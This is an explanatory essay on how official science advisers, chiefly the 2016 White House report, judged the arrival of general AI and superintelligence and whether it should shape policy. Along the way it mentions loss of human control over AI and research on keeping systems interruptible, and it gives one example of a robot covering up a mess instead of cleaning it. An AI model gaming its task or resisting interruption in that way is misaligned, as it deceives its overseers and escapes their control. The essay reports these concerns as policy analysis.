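# How Official Science Advisers Judged the Arrival of General AI Before 2023

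## General AI, superintelligence and the bodies that advised governments

Between 2016 and 2022, science advisers to governments wrote some of the first official documents on artificial intelligence (AI). They worked for the White House, the British government, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Most of them either judged that a machine as capable as a person at every kind of mental work was decades away or did not raise the matter. Most also said little or nothing in their recommendations about machines far more capable than people. Computer scientists and philosophers had argued about such machines since at least the 1960s, and the advisers adopted most of their vocabulary.

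### The terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as translating text, playing the board game Go or labelling photographs. All the AI in use in 2016 was narrow. A program that could beat the best human Go players could be unable to play noughts and crosses. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, called such abilities "specialised tricks", and the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used her phrase in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

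General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The White House used nearly that definition in October 2016. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, used a different one in a January 2017 study. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, JASON's scientists took AGI to mean a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals and act with purpose. A system that matched people at every intellectual task but acted only on instruction would meet the White House definition but might well fail to meet JASON's.

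Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. It differs from general AI in degree, but the difference is large, since a machine that reasons about as well as a competent adult would count as general AI but not as superintelligence.

In this debate, a timeline is a belief about when general AI will arrive. It can be a date, a range of dates or a probability of arrival by some year. The form matters because two people may agree that 2050 is the most likely date, yet one may put the chance of arrival within the next ten years at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand. For a government deciding what to do now, that difference probably matters more than the date they agree on.

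### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the worry about superintelligence goes back to an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again, until human intelligence lay far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

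Good's argument gives no date. It starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything and does not explain how to build one. It also leaves the pace of improvement open. Each new design might come faster than the last, or each improvement might be harder to find, in which case progress could slow even with very clever designers.

Vernor Vinge later called the same event a "singularity", a term from mathematics, and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the name. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who co-chaired the White House's subcommittee on AI in 2016, objected to it in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten defined a mathematical singularity as a point at which a growth rate goes to infinity. Exponential growth never reaches such a point because its doubling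 time stays constant. Computing power that doubles every 18 months, for example, grows roughly ten-billion-fold in fifty years but remains finite. A literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero. A quantity that doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, would reach infinity at the end of the second year. Felten, a self-described sceptic, knew of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence, and thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

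A reader posting as Paul Christiano disputed that last point in the comments. Annual population growth rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, so growth has itself sped up over long stretches of history. Christiano granted that it must eventually hit limits, but saw an open question in whether it could first reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would be happy to call a singularity. That seems the more useful way to put it, because Felten's objection rules out only infinite speed, and Good's argument needed only machines that improve much faster than people can follow.

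### How the question reached officials

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on them, much as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He saw one human advantage, which was that people would move first. Miles Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Famous people gave similar warnings to a much larger audience. The physicist Stephen Hawking, writing in 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, called AI "our biggest existential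 threat". JASON's scientists singled out Musk's remark for criticism, according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

Meanwhile narrow AI was improving faster than specialists had expected, largely because of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple units on large amounts of data. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, October 2016) gives error rates for ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify what a photograph shows. The best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go offers more choices per move than chess, and many researchers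 had regarded it as an unsolved grand challenge. AlphaGo could only play Go, so people could read the match as a sign that general AI was coming or as one more specialised trick.

Narrow AI would have brought most government advisers to the subject even without the warnings about superintelligence, but those warnings raised a question that the advisers then had to answer or pass over. The White House held five public workshops during 2016 and invited written comments in June, which brought 161 responses. In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in March, the month of the AlphaGo match, but the reason it gave was that the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the committee asked for one. British officials and scholars had also met in February, before the match, to discuss the legal and ethical side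 of AI already in use.

### The advisory bodies

A 1976 act created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director advises the US president on science and technology. OSTP also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the executive branch coordinates science policy across federal departments. In May 2016 the council set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from 20 departments and agencies, including NASA, the Treasury and the CIA. Part of its job was to watch for important technical milestones. It could recommend action to agencies but not order it. But the agencies were in effect advising themselves, so a document they drafted together came closer to government policy than anything an outside panel could write.

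The British counterpart is the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the prime minister and the Cabinet. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who in 2016 was Mark Walport, leads it. Its *About us* page describes it as operationally independent, although it belongs to a ministry for administrative purposes, and its advice is not binding. Walport's 2016 paper for GO-Science, *Artificial intelligence*, has a foreword by a minister, Matt Hancock, but the views in it are formally Walport's own. The paper lists ideas for governing AI, such as an ombudsman or certificates for people who write algorithms, but Walport added that none of them was a proposal for government policy. The Commons committee that quoted Boden consists of MPs, and one of its duties is to scrutinise GO-Science.

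The European Commission, which proposes laws for the European Union, had several sources of advice:

- The High-Level Expert Group on AI was temporary. Officials first planned for up to 30 members and then appointed 52, from universities, business and civil society, as they announced in the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group was to draft ethics guidelines and recommend policy on "mid to long-term challenges and opportunities". It aimed at consensus, and members on the losing side of a vote could attach their reasons. A footnote in the European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* settles its standing: what the group produced would not bind the Commission to any follow-up.
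- The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is older and smaller. Under European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), it has at most 15 members, who serve as individuals and give the Commission independent advice. They may take up a subject on their own initiative if the department responsible agrees. Their opinions go to the Commission's president, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and none of these has to act on them.
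- The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. Its staff published a long survey, *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, in 2018, according to a chronology by AI Watch, the Commission's own monitoring service for AI. Even so, a standard notice in its publications, such as the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (2020), warns readers not to take the science in them as the Commission's policy.

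The OECD's experts had the most direct route from a discussion paper to a text that governments adopted. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out principles for trustworthy AI. The group's work fed into a Recommendation on AI, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. OECD Recommendations have no legal force, but countries that sign up to one commit politically to following it. The committee continued the arrangement by creating a standing Network of Experts that July, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), and the network first met in early 2020. Its members come from government, business, universities and civil society, and their role is informal.

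JASON is unusual among these advisory bodies for its reputation for secrecy. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in an online directory of archival records, describes a group of 30 to 40 scientists, most of them university professors and some of them Nobel laureates. A steering committee chooses the members, who spend each summer in La Jolla, California, working on questions from government agencies. The Department of Defense is the main client for the work on AI. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Motherboard that the reports are "purely advisory" and that JASON writes them only because the department asks and pays for them. He also said they are often influential, and a department spokesperson said that officials read every report and consider it when deciding which research to fund.

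### Three claims that sound alike

People who played down general AI in these years tended to make one or more of three claims: that general AI is far off, that superintelligence will probably never come, and that governments can do nothing useful about either one now. These claims are easy to mix up. In summarising JASON's study, the Federation of American Scientists placed sentient machines "still somewhere far over the horizon" and then added that they might remain fiction for good, which shifts from when such machines will arrive to whether they ever will. The two questions also need different evidence. Forecasts, including surveys of AI researchers, and the speed of recent progress help estimate how far off general AI is. Whether superintelligence is possible at all depends on arguments about what machines can do in principle, which trends in progress can't settle.

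Andrew Owen Martin, the secretary of a British society for AI research, told Motherboard that general AI was "not even possible" and compared the project to digging a tunnel to the Moon. Others accepted that general AI was possible and doubted only Good's intelligence explosion. The National Science and Technology Council allowed in a footnote that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. Someone who believes this has ruled out only a sudden superintelligence, since a gradual rise would still end with machines far ahead of people.

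A long timeline does not by itself justify inaction, though it is easy to assume that it does. If general AI is thirty years away, governments that need five years to prepare lose little by waiting, but governments that need forty are already late. The case for waiting therefore also depends on an estimate of how long preparation takes, which is rarely given. Conversely, a person could expect general AI within five years and think that governments could do nothing about it. Tegmark's position illustrates the difference between forecasts and policy. Tegmark, who had signed the 2014 warning with Hawking, told Motherboard in January 2017 that JASON was right to think existential threats unlikely in the near term. In the same interview, he pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which were already a danger.

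The White House's advisers separated the claims more clearly than most. In one chapter of their October 2016 report, they said general AI was at least decades away, doubted in a footnote that an intelligence explosion was likely or even possible, and argued on separate grounds that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

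## Why the White House report of October 2016 put general AI decades away

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 October 2016, judged that general AI was at least decades away. The report took about five months from the creation of the AI subcommittee in May. Ed Felten, then deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was its executive secretary. The National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology then reviewed the draft and agreed with it.

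OSTP gathered most of its evidence quickly and in public. It co-hosted five workshops with universities or scholarly societies between 24 May and 7 July, in Seattle, Washington, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. They covered law and governance, social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and economic effects. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The request for written comments closed on 22 July, and OSTP published the replies on 6 September. No workshop was about when general AI would arrive, although officials did ask researchers how they would recognise it coming. The National Science and Technology Council describes no poll that asked participants for a date or a probability.

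### The statements about timing

In their covering letter, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of people in the next 20 years. They did expect machines to match and beat people at more and more individual tasks.

In the body of the report, the council wrote more firmly that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It credited this view to "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community", and the Committee on Technology agreed. "Private-sector" seems to mean anyone outside government, since the council also uses the label for the workshops' co-hosts, most of which were universities.

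The report describes a consensus that general AI was "at least decades" away, but its footnote 14 puts expert opinion on the arrival date anywhere "from 2030 to centuries from now". In 2016 the year 2030 was only 14 years off, so experts at the early end of that range can't have shared the consensus. The two statements are compatible if those experts were few, but the footnote gives no proportions, names no experts and cites no source for the range.

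In their letter, Holdren and Smith left a small chance that general AI would arrive within 20 years, while a reader of the body alone would think the experts had ruled it out. Their phrase "very unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a hundred. In the one survey that the council quotes, half of the AI researchers put the odds at 50% or better by 2040, which makes the letter look overconfident. For both the letter and the survey to be right, the chance of general AI would have to climb from very unlikely to about even in the four years after 2036. The council did call the survey's predictions highly uncertain.

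None of these statements includes a central estimate of when general AI will arrive. They give policymakers only a rough period in which it will certainly or almost certainly not arrive.

### The chasm between narrow and general AI

The council's case that general AI was decades away takes up one paragraph and two footnotes. The council wrote that a "broad chasm" seems to separate narrow from general AI, and that attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little headway over many decades. It explained this in footnote 12 by describing narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, each solved with a shared toolkit of methods plus some algorithms made for that problem alone. Because every application seemed to need its own methods, nobody had been able to generalise a single solution.

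Other experts described the field in almost the same words. Six weeks before the White House report, a panel of 17 specialists convened from Stanford published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel found no "general purpose" AI and wrote that each application took years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". Two of the project's leaders, Grosz and Stone, later wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that a system able to help drive a car may not be able to fold laundry, because the two jobs make very different demands on reasoning and need different algorithms.

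Even driving was difficult for the narrow methods of the time. In its case study, the council noted that existing systems could handle parts of the job, such as navigation or some kinds of perception, but that combining those parts and ranking their importance was harder. A program that simply obeys every traffic law will not cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, as a skilled driver would. The chasm the council described between narrow and general AI was therefore accurate for the systems that existed in 2016.

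It is a weaker reason to expect general AI to take decades. Two pages after footnote 12, the council describes machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems", and the procedure it sets out is the same for every task. An engineer picks a mathematical model with many adjustable parameters, defines a score for how well the model matches a set of examples, and adjusts the parameters to raise the score. To move from spotting fraudulent log-ins to labelling photographs, the engineer changes only the examples and perhaps the structure of the model.

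That procedure was also displacing the other methods in footnote 12. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence reported that data-driven learning had displaced the field's traditional approaches. Theorem proving and logic-based reasoning were getting less attention, planning had faded, and even recently popular probabilistic methods were going out of favour. Deep learning had transformed computer vision and was making inroads into speech and language.

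This doesn't refute the footnote, because a method that works for many tasks is different from a system that can do many tasks. A network trained on photographs still couldn't translate a sentence. But researchers at the workshops had told officials that one sign of approaching general AI would be a single method doing work that used to need several, and something like that was happening. The Stanford panel thought it would not continue. It expected older forms of AI to return as practitioners ran into "the inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches", meaning systems in which one network learns every step from raw input to final answer. The forecast that general AI was at least decades away depended on that expectation more than the council made clear in its footnotes.

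The argument from fifty years of little headway has a similar gap. Slow progress in the past is evidence against fast progress in the future only if the cause of the slowness remains. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, explained the slowness differently in slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*. According to Selman, the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Other branches of AI had spent decades on reasoning and planning, assuming that something else would give machines sight and hearing, but nothing did. Selman held that machine perception was now starting to work, so researchers could finally connect those older techniques to the world.

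The council knew most of the facts behind this explanation. It attributed the progress since 2010 to large data sets, better learning algorithms and more powerful computers, each building on the others, and it noted that the success of very large networks had surprised some experts. But it never asked whether these three changes made the previous fifty years a poor guide to future progress. Selman's slides also list what machines still lacked, including common sense. In one example, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the machine has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. People do this easily, but Selman thought it was still unknown whether machines could learn to.

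### The record of over-optimism

Footnote 14 gives past forecasts as a reason for caution. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years later. Early forecasts about automatic translation were also wildly optimistic.

The council could have strengthened its case with two more early predictions. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, reports that in the same talk Simon gave computers ten years to write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. In 1959, some years before he published his argument for an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, a range that ended around 1989.

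But these are forecasts by famous enthusiasts, and the researchers around them may have been more careful. In 1973 Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, quotes a summary in which almost all participants expected human-level computing to take more than 20 years, and they divided roughly evenly between 20, 50 and more. The majority were right that it would take more than 20 years. A history that covers only Simon and Good omits these researchers, who are a better comparison for a claim about what the expert community thinks.

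Experts have also underestimated progress in AI. In 2004 no team finished a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Stanford panel notes that by 2015 companies were developing and deploying self-driving cars, which few people in 2000 had predicted. The panel expected autonomous transport to be commonplace "soon", so it was bolder about cars than about general AI, though the history of over-optimism in footnote 14 might equally have made it hesitate over cars.

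The council knew that forecasters had a poor record. In footnote 45, it cites a review of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years, in which predictions reaching more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also cites a review of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. People usually conclude from the second review that forecasts of "20 years" are too early, which is a reason to move the expected date later. The first review also casts doubt on the council's own forecast of "at least decades," since that reaches more than ten years ahead too, and this is a reason to widen the range of dates at both ends. The council moved the date later but did not widen the range.

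The argument from over-optimism is also weak because it would apply equally well in any year, including 1975, 1995 and the year before general AI arrived. It is a good reason to distrust a confident early date, but it can't help anyone notice that conditions have changed.

### What the consensus rested on

Footnote 14 cites no source for the spread of expert opinion, so a reader has to reconstruct the consensus from the material the council had. In a later chapter, on monitoring progress, the council names three projects that had tried to forecast the future of AI: a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, and AI100. The council does not present any of them as the basis for "at least decades", but they are the obvious places to look.

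The AAAI panel's conclusions concern superintelligence, not when general AI will arrive. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Selman. Its 25 participants talked by email and phone for some months and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It gives no date for human-level AI. Its closest comment on timing is that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The panel also recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, though some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate its likelihood.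 Someone could share all these doubts and still expect general AI in fifteen years.

The 2009 interim report was also old evidence by 2016, since it predates the advances in deep learning that set off the boom. Selman's slides, from five years later, describe a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. Progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, and more of them saw human-level AI and beyond as approaching. Selman had co-chaired the panel and was reporting on his own field, so his slides are better evidence of how opinion had moved than the report is. But they record one person's impression and are not based on a count.

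AI100 was new, and its report matches the council's in tone. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought that machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. In its overview it went further, writing that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible". But AI100's standing committee had asked the panel to consider how AI was likely to affect a typical North American city by 2030, not to forecast general AI, and the panel chose to concentrate on eight areas, such as transport, health care and education. Neither the executive summary nor the overview gives a date for general AI. Grosz and Stone explain that the panel concentrated on specialised technologies because generalised intelligence was "much further from realization", so the distance of general AI was a premise of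 the study.

They add that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, to provide a balanced and sober assessment. That is reasonable when writing for the public, but it is a poor way to measure the spread of expert opinion because it filters out the people with the most unusual timelines.

The two studies also had many people in common, so their agreement came partly from the same researchers giving their view twice. Horvitz designed AI100 in response to the reception of the 2009 panel. The participant list for AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes five of the 17 members of the Stanford panel, among them its chair, Peter Stone. It also includes four of the seven members of the standing committee that set the panel's task, among them Horvitz and the committee's chair, Barbara Grosz.

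Grosz and Stone say that AI100 "helped shape" the OSTP workshops and the reports that followed. The AI100 report came out on 1 September, eight weeks after the last workshop, so any influence on the workshops must have come through drafts or the people involved. That is plausible, because the panel had been drafting since February and Stanford and AAAI both co-hosted workshops.

The council reports that leading AI researchers at the workshops were optimistic that rapid progress would continue, but stressed that there were many deep unanswered questions and "no clear path toward General AI". This is probably the most direct evidence that officials heard. It describes the state of knowledge in the summer of 2016 and does not by itself imply a date for general AI. A field with no clear path may be decades from its goal or one unexpected result away, and a run of recent results had surprised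 these researchers.

The written comments come closest to the council's wording. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, submitted its own comment. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts from the comments that dealt with safety and the long term. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, told OSTP that most experts thought superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were "decades away and might never be realized". Stephen Smith, for AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Nick Bostrom had described it, and that successes such as AlphaGo had given a false impression that machines already had general intelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought general AI unlikely in the near term.

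These statements are well-placed people's accounts of what their colleagues believed, and neither society supports its statement with a survey in the extracts. Both societies were talking mainly about superintelligence. The council seems to have applied "decades away" to general AI, which is less advanced and would presumably come sooner.

Other replies were more worried, although they too mostly avoided dates. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought the path to copying human brains in software was "pretty well set" and saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in general AI. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted scientists to begin work on a theory for reasoning about superintelligent machines before anyone switched one on. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI said systems that share their users' values would be needed "over the very long term", but asked for public funding early. GoodAI described its work on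 building a general system through gradual learning. MIRI chose its extracts for their subject, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 161 respondents held each view, but the respondents did include some of the people trying to build general AI or make it safe.

The word "consensus" seems accurate for the senior academics who ran the field's societies and study panels, but it seems to overstate agreement beyond them. The report's reception among such people supports this. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, praised it in November 2016 for introducing a note of sanity. In the published version of his review, *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (Bundy, 2017), he wrote that progress in general AI had been disappointing, "with no sign that this will improve in the foreseeable future". Bundy was more definite than the council, which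 had at least mentioned 2030.

### Obama's remark, and the advisers afterwards

President Obama gave the same judgement to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine, which had invited him to guest-edit an issue. Its interview with him and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, went online on 12 October, according to MIT News, the same date as Holdren and Smith's letter. "My impression, based on talking to my top science advisers," Obama said, was that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". Inverse and Splinter both reported the remark. Splinter's article, *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*, discussed it alongside the White House report and noted Ito's comment that "a few people" disagreed.

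Obama was more specific elsewhere in the interview, in a passage that MIRI reprints. He saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching, and supposed that it might arrive "over the course of three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", if it ever did. That would put it between about 2046 and 2066. His advisers' letter had said that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years, and their report does not single out 30 to 50 years as the likely range. Obama acknowledged that he was speaking loosely, but a lower bound is easily mistaken for an estimate, and his shortest figure was at least a decade longer than the one in the letter. He also assumed that people would see general AI coming and that his children's or grandchildren's generation would have time to "figure it out".

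The advisers' later work gives little evidence of whether they would have moved the date. Felten returned to Princeton and was still a sceptic in the 2018 blog post on the singularity, but he was arguing about how fast machines could improve, not when general AI would arrive. Lyons joined the steering committee of the AI Index, an offshoot of AI100 that publishes yearly measurements of activity and technical progress in the field. But Grosz and Stone, whose panel's thinking had been close to the White House's, restated their view in an article dated December 2018, writing that a general-purpose AI that engineers could build into any device to make it more intelligent "remains science fiction".

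## Why the White House report said superintelligence should have little effect on policy

The forecast that general AI was at least decades away did not by itself tell the government what to do about superintelligence. The National Science and Technology Council dealt with that question in one paragraph of its October 2016 report, using an argument that at first sight does not depend on dates:

1. Superintelligent AI, and the harm that people fear from it, is a long-term and speculative matter.
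2. The best way to build the capacity to deal with it is to attack the milder risks that AI already poses to security, privacy and safety, while paying for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
3. In the near to medium term, the government should therefore adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
4. So the fears "should have little impact on current policy".

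If the best policy is the same whether or not superintelligence arrives, its probability doesn't affect the decision, and officials can act without settling what the experts disagree about. The council still wrote that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence, and that people who build or use AI should consider long-term social and ethical questions as well as technical ones.

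### Where the timeline comes in

The paragraph gives no date and does not refer to the forecast on the previous page of the report. But if officials had known in 2016 that superintelligence would arrive in 2020, better privacy rules and safer drones would have done little to prepare the country, and nobody would have said that the same policies suited both cases. The claim holds only if superintelligence lies beyond the near to medium term, and the council did not say how many years that covers. By calling the concerns "long-term", the council included the forecast in its description of them, where a reader is unlikely to question it.

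Some readers at the time saw that the advice depended on the forecast. *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, a blog post by the economists Agrawal and Goldfarb and a colleague (2016), lists three reasons for the council's position. The first is that many experts thought general AI infeasible in the short or medium run.

The word "almost" also covers a difference in spending. A government certain that the fears were groundless would spend nothing on learning to manage superintelligence, while one certain that they were right would spend a great deal. The council recommended some spending, which is a sensible compromise for a government that doesn't know. But the right amount still depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come, and the paragraph gives no amount.

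### What waiting costs

An example shows how much the timeline matters. Suppose that preparing for general AI takes 15 years. According to the National Science and Technology Council, researchers told officials in 2016 that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. Methods for controlling AI could easily take as long. Suppose also that general AI has a 10% chance of arriving within those 15 years. Many people would call that "very unlikely", the phrase in the report's covering letter.

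Even a government that starts at once then has a one-in-ten chance of being too late. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, about 0.7%, each delay makes this worse:

| Work starts | Work finishes | Chance that general AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2031 | 10% |
| 2021 | 2036 | 13% |
| 2026 | 2041 | 16% |
| 2031 | 2046 | 19% |

Waiting five years adds about three percentage points to the risk of being unprepared. If preparation cost $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015, the delay would save at most $500 million. Dividing that by the added risk gives about $16 billion, so waiting saves money on balance only if being unprepared would cost the country less than that. For comparison, the council quotes an estimate that air transport delays cost $31.2 billion in 2007 alone. The $16 billion threshold assumes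 that preparation would prevent the whole loss. If it prevented only a tenth, the threshold would rise to about $160 billion, which is still tiny compared with the loss if people lost control of their destiny or died out, outcomes that the council mentions.

The chance of arrival may vary from year to year, and the survey the council quotes, which gives even odds by 2040, suggests that it would rise. If the survey was right, a government that waited until 2026 to begin would probably finish too late.

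A good argument for the council's view is that nobody in 2016 knew what general AI would look like, so early work might have addressed the wrong kind of machine, and the same money might have achieved far more ten years later. This is a strong reason to delay some technical research, but a weaker reason to delay building institutions, such as international agreements or a government office that understands what companies are developing, because these take years to set up whatever form the technology takes.

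### Which policies would have differed

The written comments from the summer of 2016 support the council's argument, because the people most worried about superintelligence made modest requests. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a comment that the institute reprints, recommended against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good in the near future. He wanted more technical research on safety and control. Nick Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed four research topics, including how to keep a learning system behaving as intended when human feedback is sparse and how to ensure that people can always interrupt it.

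Companies wanted some of the same research for commercial reasons. X, formerly Google X, endorsed a list of problems that Google researchers and others had published that year, such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Stephen Smith told the White House on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's superintelligence, but he also asked for public money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. People on both sides of the dispute were asking for similar research, so it is not surprising that MIRI welcomed the council's report, calling the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

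But this agreement covers mainly research, and the council also claimed that dealing with today's risks was the best way to build capacity for later ones. Regulators deal with today's risks largely by learning from experience. The council described how the transport department allowed more uses of automated vehicles and drones as evidence of safe operation accumulated. Andrew Critch of MIRI warned that this habit would not carry over to superintelligence. He thought machine learning researchers often found it quicker to build something and see what happened than to work out the result in advance. With a superintelligent machine they might not get a second try, so he wanted them trained to search for ways their own systems could fail, as computer security staff do, a skill that more practice with drones would do little to teach.

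Soares advised policymakers to encourage AI designers to cooperate in the long term, perhaps through projects spanning several countries and companies, so that they would not race each other. A government concerned only with privacy and road safety has no particular reason to encourage such cooperation, and the council was arguing for more investment and faster progress. If superintelligence might be dangerous, the ability to slow a race is among the first things a government would want, and it would need other governments to cooperate.

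Bill Hibbard, who had argued for democratic control of AI in the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, wanted the policy that differed most from the council's. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked the council for reporting that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing, and instead compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard argued that underestimating AI had led the council to weak recommendations on transparency. The council asked for openness about how federally funded state and local systems reach decisions. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. Hibbard also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems everywhere, as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.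 Nobody would build such a detection programme to protect privacy, and building it would take many years. Whether or not it was a good idea in 2016, the proposal shows that someone who believed the fears about superintelligence could want a very different policy.

The third reason Agrawal and Goldfarb saw for the council's position, which they marked as implied, was that nobody knew the right policies for general AI and that these might conflict with policies for narrow AI, whose benefits were more certain. This reason fits badly with the claim that the policies are almost identical. Agrawal and Goldfarb also suggested that another country could attract investment by planning for general AI sooner, for example by granting machines property rights.

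Alan Bundy, the Edinburgh AI researcher, wrote in a review that the council "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", and he repeated the argument that the immediate actions should be the same whether or not it happens. His complaints were about narrow AI. The council had not discussed how to get explanations out of machine-learning programs, had nothing to say about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect, and had put off the hard questions about autonomous weapons. On jobs, he criticised the council for not stressing how slowly society adjusts compared with the pace of AI. This is the same lead-time problem, but he did not apply it to superintelligence.

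### Footnote 15 and Felten's reasons

How much warning a government gets depends partly on whether machines would improve gradually or in an intelligence explosion. In footnote 15, the National Science and Technology Council doubted an explosion and offered a gradual rise as another plausible outcome, but gave no reasons or source. Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, published four blog posts on the subject in January 2018, a year after the administration ended. The posts can't prove what the subcommittee had in mind, but they are the fullest account of that doubt by one of the subcommittee's leaders.

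In his first post on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Felten argued that growth could not literally become infinite. In the second, he considered whether it would be explosive. I. J. Good had said that a machine smarter than people would design a better one. Felten asked how much better, and used computer chess as a guide. Chess players' strength is measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% in their games. The best programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the quality of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. A gain of about 50 points a year adds up to 1,500 points over 30 years, while computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about a million-fold. So each doubling, even with help from better algorithms, added only about 75 points.

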